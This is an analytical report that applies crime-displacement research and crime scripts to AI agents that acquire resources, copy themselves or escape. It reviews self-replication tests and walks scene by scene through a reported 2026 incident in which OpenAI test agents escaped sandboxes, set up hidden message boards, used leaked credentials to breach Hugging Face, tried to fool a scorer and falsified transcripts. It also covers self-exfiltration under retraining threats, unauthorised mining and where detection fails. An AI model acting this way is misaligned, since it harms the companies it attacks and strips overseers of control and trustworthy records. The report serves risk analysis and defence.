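*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of mainly situational projects. Guerette and Bowers started from more than 200 evaluations, but the rest had not checked for displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with either effect. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations and diffusion in 27 percent. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of these observations by type.

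| What changed | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Evaluators found displacement in 26 percent of observations, but the share of crime that moved could be quite different, because displacement in a single observation might involve a handful of offences or most of them. Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied overall only because of the results for place. Displacement is more common in each of the other four rows, which together give 28 percent for displacement and 17 percent for diffusion. Evaluators looked for a change of method only 49 times, so there is little evidence on whether offenders find another way to commit the same offence.

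A measure can reduce crime overall even if it displaces some crime. If it prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur nearby, there are still 50 fewer in total. In a subset of 13 studies that allowed this comparison, Guerette and Bowers found that when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* cautions that many of the reviewed studies had designs too weak for a confident judgement. Guerette adds that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or switch to offences that people seldom report, and displacement would then look like success.

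Later reviews mostly find that displacement is limited. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 quasi-experiments, which compare areas without random assignment, and concludes that displacement is uncommon even when measures cover areas larger than a few streets. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places. Most of the measures reduced crime without displacing much of it to nearby areas. The effects were modest to moderate, and generally larger for policing than for situational prevention.

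Rational choice theory suggests that many offenders don't move elsewhere because moving takes effort and the next opportunity may not be worth it. Guerette cites a street prostitution market in London, where there was little sign of relocation after road closures and intensive policing. Researchers learned that many of the women had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up when it became harder and riskier. Guerette expects people with an addiction or a criminal career to be more persistent, and offenders generally to prefer places and methods they know. But he warns that much of this theory about where displaced crime will go remains untested.

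### When moving costs almost nothing

This reply to the critics is weaker online. Ife and colleagues describe moving operations as effectively "free" for cybercriminals, compared with moving in the physical world. If a blacklist blocks a server that sends spam, the operator can change the server's address and carry on. Ife and colleagues distinguish this kind of move from adaptation, in which offenders study a defence and learn to get past it.

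A defence can even help offenders. Hartel and Junger report that a major internet provider built a system to block child sexual abuse material, but the system leaked the list of blocked sites, which offenders could use to take evasive action. Richard Clayton, who described the problem in 2005, concluded that nobody could install such a system and then forget about it.

There is much less evidence about situational measures online than on the street. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2023), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, report growing interest in using the techniques against cybercrime. But *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, reports that criminologists had applied only a few of them to it. One group of experiments showed warning banners to people who had broken into a computer system.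 Some banners reduced repeat visits or the number of commands that intruders typed, and others had no effect. The banners also appeared to shorten intrusions, which may leave less time to do damage but also leaves less time to observe the intruder.

Police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, shows what partial success can look like when offenders can easily return. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary by researchers who studied what happened after police seized the sites' domains, concludes that the authorities probably cannot eliminate the market but can keep pushing it back. The researchers would consider it a success if booters went from being casual tools for teenagers and gamers to niche services for more committed criminals. On Guerette's account, these committed criminals are also the customers most likely to look for another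 supplier.

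## A script for AI resource acquisition and escape

A script for an AI system that gathers resources or escapes has to rest mostly on threat models and laboratory tests, because there are few real cases. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such a system, reported that nobody had confirmed a case by June 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion came a month later. This section leaves it out for now so that the script can be tested on a case that wasn't used to write it.

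### What an agent would need to keep going

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its "rogue replication" threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A year later the RepliBench benchmark broke the problem into tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with them and enough hardware can run it.

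The agent needs access to a copy of a model, computing power to run it, income (or computers it doesn't pay for), and a way to survive when people try to shut it down.

An agent may not need to copy its weights. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it could leave them where they are and rent the use of a model from a company that hosts one. It would then need to move only its instructions, memory and the software that connects it to its tools. But the hosting company could stop it by closing its account, which nobody could do to an agent that runs its own weights on its own machine.

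Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) arrange these needs as levels of independence in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computers and can stop it by withdrawing them. An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs no longer needs the sponsor's money, but it still depends on a particular host or account. If it can also start copies of itself on other hosts, it can survive the loss of any one of them. At the highest level, it revises its own code and methods as conditions change. Qu and colleagues think such agents are a near-term possibility, though they acknowledge little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

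They express survival through copying as a race, in which new copies have to appear faster than defenders remove old ones:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

AI copies can still die out even if they multiply faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy independently makes new copies at a steady rate and is removed at a lower steady rate. The chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear is the removal rate divided by the copying rate. If copying is twice as fast as removal, this happens half the time, mostly while there are still few copies. In practice, removals are often linked, because a cloud company that closes one account may stop every copy that account was paying for.

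Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay releases. By May 2026, neither company's policy automatically required a response when a model did well on a replication test.

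### Four tracks and the conditions they share

An agent might gain resources or freedom that nobody authorised by four main routes.

An AI might escape its sandbox and reach systems the sandbox was meant to block. Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did this by finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, without copying itself anywhere.

An agent might make unauthorised use of the developer's own computers, for instance by running extra instances on hardware meant for another project. It does not need to leave the developer's systems to do this, so a stronger barrier between the sandbox and the internet would not stop it.

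An AI might obtain money, accounts or computing power from outside organisations, or run a copy of itself on a computer that its developer does not control.

Cornish used the term "tracks" for alternative routes. Each of these can be complete in itself, but they can also follow one another. An agent that leaves a sandbox gains the connection it needs to reach an outside company, and the money or computing power it gets there can support a copy. But if a business has already given the agent a browser and a payment card, it can acquire outside resources without escaping first.

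The table compares what an agent on each track depends on. "Gained" means that the agent acquires the item along the way.

| Condition | Leaving a sandbox | Using the developer's computers | Obtaining resources outside | Running a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that can change things, such as a command line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to act before anyone steps in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
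| A working credential or account | Sometimes | Usually | Usually, or gained | Usually |
| A connection beyond the developer's network | Often gained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power beyond the task's allowance | No | Gained | Sometimes gained | Yes |
| Income | No | No | Sometimes gained | Only if the agent pays its way |
| Access to a model after the original instance stops | No | Only for lasting use | Only for lasting use | Yes |

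The two conditions common to all four tracks, tools and time to work, would be the most valuable to remove, but an agent can't do its job without them. Credentials are a better candidate because most tracks use them, and an operator can often limit what a credential gives access to without making legitimate work impossible.

### Obtaining money, accounts or computing power outside

The next table divides the outside-resources track into Cornish's nine scenes. It assumes that a business, the operator, has deployed an agent with a browser and a command line.

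In the last column, "incident" means that an agent took the step without permission during real use or development, and "test" means that researchers set up the situation. "Authorised use" means that people told an agent to take the step, which shows that it is possible but not that an agent would do it unasked. An asterisk marks a scene in which honest work can leave the same trace.

| Scene and function | What must already be true | Trace | Who could interrupt | Seen so far |
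|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation*: get tools and information | The operator grants tools and a long task | Permission settings, tool log | Operator | Authorised use |
| Entry*: reach an outside service | The network allows the connection | Outgoing connections | Operator | Test, incident |
| Precondition: get through registration | The service accepts the details | Sign-up record, details that match nobody | The service | Test, incident |
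| Instrumental precondition*: choose a source of money or access | A source lies within the agent's abilities | Searches and plans in the log | Operator, if someone reads the log | Incident for access, authorised use for money |
| Instrumental initiation*: offer work, place an order or try a login | The service is open to the agent | Bids, orders, login attempts | Marketplace or account owner | Incident for access, authorised use for money |
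| Instrumental actualisation*: gain control of the money or access | The agent controls an account, key or wallet | Payment or login record | Payment company or account owner | Incident for access, authorised use for money |
| Doing*: use it to run programs or buy services | A seller accepts the payment or login | Bills, computing use | Cloud or model provider | Test, in parts |
| Postcondition: keep it after the task ends | A process or login outlasts the task | Renewals or activity with no open task | Provider, operator | Imagined |
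| Exit: stop depending on the operator | Another source of computing power and model access | An account with no responsible person | Cloud or model provider | Imagined |

In criminologists' terms, the operator is the agent's handler, the provider is a place manager, and the account's owner is a guardian if the owner would notice an intruder and could respond. Control passes from the operator to outside companies as the script goes on, and by the last scene the agent may no longer be running on anything the operator can switch off.

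The incident entries for access come mainly from one episode. OpenAI asked a model for county earnings data, and the model tried throwaway email addresses and a leaked key. The model got into an account but earned no money, so the episode supports the middle of the script for only one kind of resource.

The test entry for registration comes from an experiment that Bollinger and colleagues describe. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions asked an agent to build an iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that proved unnecessary. Partway through, it reorganised its work without being asked and cut its running costs tenfold. In a separate instance, the agent made up a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they found out only when they later read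 the logs.

The agent was authorised to publish the application, and its operators presumably welcomed saving money. But the agent invented the number instead of asking the operators, who could have supplied a real one. A registration check could catch this sort of small lapse before anything valuable changed hands.

### Whether an agent could pay its way

An agent that buys its own computing power needs to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as a break-even condition over a chosen period, such as a week:

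E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are running or renting a model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Retries have a separate term because an agent pays for failed attempts too.

Qu and colleagues' best example of earnings is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million tokens of text a day for about $75, or $525 a week. At that price, the blogging agent would lose money. But Qu and colleagues also cite a system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would leave $32 of the $200 for other expenses. These figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any particular agent broke even, but they do show that a fall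 in the price of running a model can let an agent cover its costs even if it gets no better at earning.

Evidence from more demanding work was weaker. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as architectural design and game development, an agent that Qu and colleagues describe as state of the art successfully completed only 2.5 percent of projects. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. Qu and colleagues also say that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together, so an agent may score well while losing money.

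The condition does not apply to an agent that takes computing power without paying, because it can keep running with no income until the owner notices. Evidence that agents are bad at earning money is therefore reassuring only about agents that try to earn it.

### What cryptocurrency changes

Cryptocurrency mainly affects the scene in which the agent gains control of money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, start from the controls in ordinary banking, where a bank has to identify its customers and can freeze an account or reverse a payment. Cryptocurrency generally belongs to whoever holds a secret key. No central company has to approve a transfer, and normally nobody can undo one. An agent can hold a key, and so control cryptocurrency, even though it has no legal identity with which to open a bank account.

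Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency is almost the same as the ability to acquire resources. They also discuss smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay out automatically when someone meets set conditions. These could help an agent hire people who would not otherwise trust it to pay. They want developers to test agents for such abilities before release, including agents that were never meant to have a wallet.

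Their paper also lists several places where someone can still intervene. These include exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and companies that hold keys for customers. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze balances. The ledger is usually public, so investigators can follow payments between addresses even if they don't know who owns them. Marino and Juels accept that these points of intervention make the harms milder, but warn that determined users find ways past many of the controls.

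Marino and Juels's argument supports a narrower conclusion than their claim of "categorically new" harms. Cryptocurrency removes the bank that could block a payment or freeze the money, but the company selling computing power can still ask who the customer is or refuse the sale. Because the payments are irreversible, an agent also can't recall money it sends by mistake or is tricked into sending. Marino and Juels describe one agent that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000.

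### Where honest work looks the same

Six of the nine scenes in the table carry an asterisk. Suppose an operator asks an agent to rent a server for a new website. The cloud company sees a connection, an order, a payment and a running machine. It would see the same things if the agent had rented the server without permission, and it usually has no record of whether anyone approved the purchase.

Bollinger and colleagues sort traces by who can see them. Anyone can search public code or incident databases. Platforms and network companies can see some connections and patterns of use. The most informative records, such as the agent's step-by-step log, stay with the operator or the model provider. People outside those organisations may therefore have to judge an agent by the traces that give the least evidence of whether it had permission.

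The experts they interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because few companies can host the most capable models and any agent that relies on one must connect to them. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and advised defenders to use the same monitoring and security practices against agents as against human attackers. These views can be reconciled, because a connection to a model provider can reveal that a program is using a model but doesn't show much about whether anyone allowed that use, now that so many businesses make such connections.

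The director's advice also covers only agents that rent their model. Some interviewees were relaxed about agents that run their own, because they thought models small enough for consumer hardware reasoned poorly. But Air and colleagues found that a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough by one published threshold to run on a high-end consumer graphics card, could break into a simple server and install a copy of itself.

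The three scenes without an asterisk are more promising places to look. An honest agent has little reason to register with invented details or to keep using an account after its task has ended, and a legitimate account should have someone responsible for it. Invented details appear at registration, while the acquisition can still be prevented, but the other two signs appear only once the agent has the resources.

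### Testing whether models can copy themselves

Until 2026, tests of self-replication mostly covered parts of the sequence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed on the subject conflicted. In one, an open model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer. The other was RepliBench, whose developers concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

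The results conflict less when they are organized by scene. On 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Most of the steps were therefore achievable separately, but the benchmark never required a model to carry them out in one sequence.

Air and colleagues did require that. They put an agent on one computer and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another, and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model there. They tracked its progress with eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. They varied the model, the wording of the instructions and the type of vulnerability across more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused.

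| Model | Runs without refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

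Judging by the final percentages, the Claude models seem to have become much better at the whole task within nine months. The middle columns show where they improved. Even the oldest model took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them but then had trouble getting the copy to work. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome both problems. Anyone relying on the difficulty of copying as a safeguard in May 2025 would have lost most of that protection by February 2026, although nobody had changed the target.

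OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the Qwen models used different software and handed the copying to a second agent. Many of the larger Qwen model's failures happened at that handover.

The Claude and GPT models also had an easier version of the problem. They run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, whereas the Qwen models copied themselves. The 81 percent figure therefore measures skill at installing a model on a computer the agent has broken into. To escape by copying itself, Opus would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic.

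In a further experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help before the researchers stopped it. The result proves that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed. If each step had the 33 percent success rate of the first target, about one chain in 27 would complete all three.

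The researchers supplied several things that an agent outside the laboratory would have to find. Each target had a single easy weakness and none of the usual extra defences. It stored login details where a successful intruder could reach them, and it had the expensive graphics processors that a model needs. The instructions also named the target. The experiment therefore covered the script's scenes from starting work on a target to running the copy, but not choosing the target. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

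Someone might notice the copying because it transfers large files (about 119 gigabytes for the bigger Qwen model) and starts a new model server, but companies that work with AI do both every day. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for businesses to detect an intrusion.

### Testing whether models copy without instructions

In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the motive came from the instruction. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to avoid supplying a motive in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). They gave agents the job of keeping an online service running and never mentioned copying. The agents worked on a cluster, a group of computers that share work, and had real commands for starting more instances of the service, which in this set-up meant more instances of themselves. The researchers wanted to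 see whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources would lead the agents to copy themselves.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the next edition of the report, added a threat, an automated process that kept reducing the number of running instances while the agent had to keep the service available. Starting more instances in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent had to create a separate deployment that the process did not touch.

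Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance in some of their runs, but only seven created the separate deployment and completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completion rate, 70 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in only 20 percent of runs but exceeded three instances in 80 percent. All the models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how capable current models are.

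Liu and colleagues call the separate deployment an "escape" and interpret the behaviour as a response to an existential threat. A simpler explanation is that the agent was following its instructions. They said it "must take appropriate measures" to keep the service available, and its permissions let it create deployments. A human engineer on call might well have done the same. The final milestone therefore measures success at the assigned job as much as any wish to survive.

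Starting far more instances than the job needs is better evidence of overstepping, but an agent can also do this by mistake. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, saw that the original was still shrinking, and created another, apparently treating the first as a failure. To show power-seeking, a test needs a clear limit and an agent that crosses it. The 2025 experiments came closer to this. Liu and colleagues report that some agents copied themselves less when resources were short, and that threats of shutdown could bring the copying back despite a prohibition.

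*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a related evaluation of more than 20 agents, warns that a high success rate in replicating is not the same as a high risk of replication. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the tested models attempted replication under operational pressure. The pressure matters to this finding because a task that penalises an agent for letting a service fail may lead a model to copy itself when it otherwise would not. Wortley would have called this feature of the setting a precipitator.

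### Being able and choosing

The results so far measure different things and are easy to confuse. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse, which estimates what it can do when told to. Counting its four refusals, the rate is 72.5 percent (29 of 40 runs), which is closer to what a person who asked would get. Refusals make a much bigger difference for the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting them lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 percent. Neither kind of rate estimates how often a model would start copying itself without being asked.

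AI models can become better at replicating themselves without showing any inclination to do so. Air and colleagues report that self-replication ability, as measured by the UK government's AI Security Institute, rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts during its evaluations. This is only limited reassurance, because a model that is told what to do in an evaluation has little occasion to do something else.

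Inclination can also change with circumstances. In another experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled evaluation, it copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. An average across all situations would hide this difference, which is what an analyst most needs to know.

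An AI seems to need less prompting to take resources than to copy itself. Marino and Juels mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency during its development, without being told to. This case fits two tracks of the script, since the agent used the developer's computers to produce something of value outside them. It doesn't show that the agent wanted a lasting supply of money.

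METR tried to assess ability and inclination together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with them, including the models' written reasoning. They asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working without any human's knowledge or permission. They concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very resistant to security measures and monitoring.

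On the track that uses the developer's own computers, this means the agent could carry out the early scenes but largely not the later ones, where it has to keep what it has gained. The companies could have withdrawn silently before approving any of their private information for publication, and METR says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion about the later scenes applies to early 2026 and may not have held for long.

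## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, scene by scene

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and source code. The script in the previous section doesn't draw on this case, so it can be tested fairly here. Most events should fit one of the scenes, and any that don't will show where the script needs changing.

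### What the investigators could see

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, published a timeline that reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline draws on logs that staff retrieved from an outside computer the agents were using as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which jump from 1,135 on July 10 to 7,677 on July 11. Such logs are good evidence of what the agents did but contain little about why they did it.

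OpenAI had the fullest records, but its technical report, published on August 26, describes its own failures. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, published an independent report the same day. They had spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most of what anyone knows about the agents' beliefs and motives comes from that reasoning, which may not show everything that drove the agents.

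OpenAI set the period for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

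Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although other instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. To check that their collection of agents was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and matched 99 to an agent in it. They therefore probably didn't miss a large group of agents, but this check can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the agents' reasoning correctly. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests. The counts and the order of events deserve more confidence than the explanations of motive.

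### A test with no honest solution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. To prove it got in, an agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran.

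Many of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. They estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and some could keep working for days.

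Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But their instructions said that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one, and they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts for this. OpenAI had not set up such a check. As Wijk and colleagues describe it, the agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

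Wortley's precipitators fit this setting well. The impossible task resembles a provocation, and the board gave agents an example to follow and weakened their restraint. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The July setting was only one cause. During training, OpenAI had asked one agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents had therefore probably learned to look for ways around broken tasks before anyone gave them an ExploitGym task.

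### Warnings before the attack

The table assigns the main events to the nine scenes and marks where someone could have interrupted them.

| Date | What agents did | Scene | Chance to interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another in the package repository | Preparation | Missed by OpenAI |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the repository | Preparation | An OpenAI team noticed, but similar activity continued |
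| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the repository | Preparation | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the repository until it failed | Preparation | Partly taken: OpenAI rebuilt it, then resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started new boards | Entry | Missed by OpenAI |
| July 9 | Took over a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company | Precondition | Missed by the customer, whose application required no login |
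| July 9–10 | Chose Hugging Face and found exposed credentials | Instrumental precondition | Missed: the credentials still worked |
| July 10 | Tried to open accounts and asked for private datasets | Instrumental initiation | Partly taken: Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots |
| July 11 | Made a server reveal its secrets, then ran commands on it | Instrumental actualisation | Missed by Hugging Face |
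| July 11–13 | Spread through the systems and copied data and code | Doing | Taken late: Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
| July 13–19 | Left behind keys that other agents later used | Postcondition | Taken late: an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| None | No agent found a way to do without OpenAI | Exit | Not needed |

The notes began on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach and left a message in the repository asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

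With the help of tips from the board, agents had exploited a flaw in the repository to reach the internet by May 26. Others, in runs that already had limited internet access, found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but it closely resembled part of that attack, in which agents entered Hugging Face's production systems more than six weeks later.

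The clearest missed opportunity came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the repository as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

When the repository failed a week later, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the system offline, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Some of their staff, however, had seen the board on June 27.

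The repairs changed the agents' methods more than their behaviour. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. The old message board had consisted of files, but agents now wrote messages in folder names. Criminologists would call this displacement of method. Rebuilding the repository had erased the old messages but could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI notes that the model had trained while the first board and the internet route were available.

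OpenAI now uses software to monitor agents' written reasoning, and believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but staff also received an alert on June 27, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

### From leaked credentials to attribution

On July 9, the agent that had started the main board noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. It asked whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, an agent found some in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

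These credentials let the agents skip the registration scene, which contains one of the script's best early signals, an account opened with invented details. Agents also tried to open accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that any succeeded. The leaked credentials belonged to real users, so the accounts would have looked legitimate. The case supports the script's emphasis on credentials but weakens the idea that checks on new accounts would catch an agent early.

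Early on July 11, the agent that found the credentials uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal production secrets. Less than 12 hours later, another agent was running commands on a server. The agents then ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or the similar benchmark CyberGym.

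July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face appears to have noticed the intrusion only after the weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring flagged it. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. This briefly made the staff less capable guardians, until they switched to a model they could run themselves.

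Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19, when agents were attacking its systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion, and that match helped OpenAI work out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

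This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. In criminological terms, OpenAI was their handler, and it identified them only because some agents had also attacked OpenAI. Without those attacks, identification might have taken longer.

### Joining, taking risks and refusing

Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests that OpenAI began launching on July 7. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of the research model and 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol.

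Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing rapidly, more than 90 percent joined in. Over the whole period the share was about 58 percent (700 of 1,200), because that total includes agents that were active at other times. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it were the ones most likely to join. Neither figure can therefore be used to estimate how often these models would attack a company in general.

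Some agents refused to carry out all or part of the attack. One decided that it was malicious and stayed out of it. Another declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, from an email account the agents had broken into. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had asked complied. The agents could therefore apply an ethical limit, but the investigators found that such concerns rarely changed what they did.

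No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in all the transcripts in which an agent considered it. One agent thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. As a preventive measure, a reporting channel would address only the second reason.

Many agents took risks for the group. Some tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into, so that others could learn whether an easier version would replace it. An agent whose experiment failed would almost certainly fail its task. Another agent, working on forced restarts, announced a test and never returned, and others then warned against repeating it. Long-running agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but apparently went ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise.

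Agents often described this as altruism, but many of the volunteers had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. One, with a large budget remaining, judged that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The volunteers therefore thought they were sacrificing little. In fact they gave up a lot, because they could have submitted the flag and passed.

OpenAI attributes the cooperation partly to training. It had taught its models to work together through an approved tool, and some had learned to improvise communication channels when the tool was unavailable. An inclination to help other agents could therefore have come from a skill OpenAI wanted them to have.

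### Answers, or clues about the scorer

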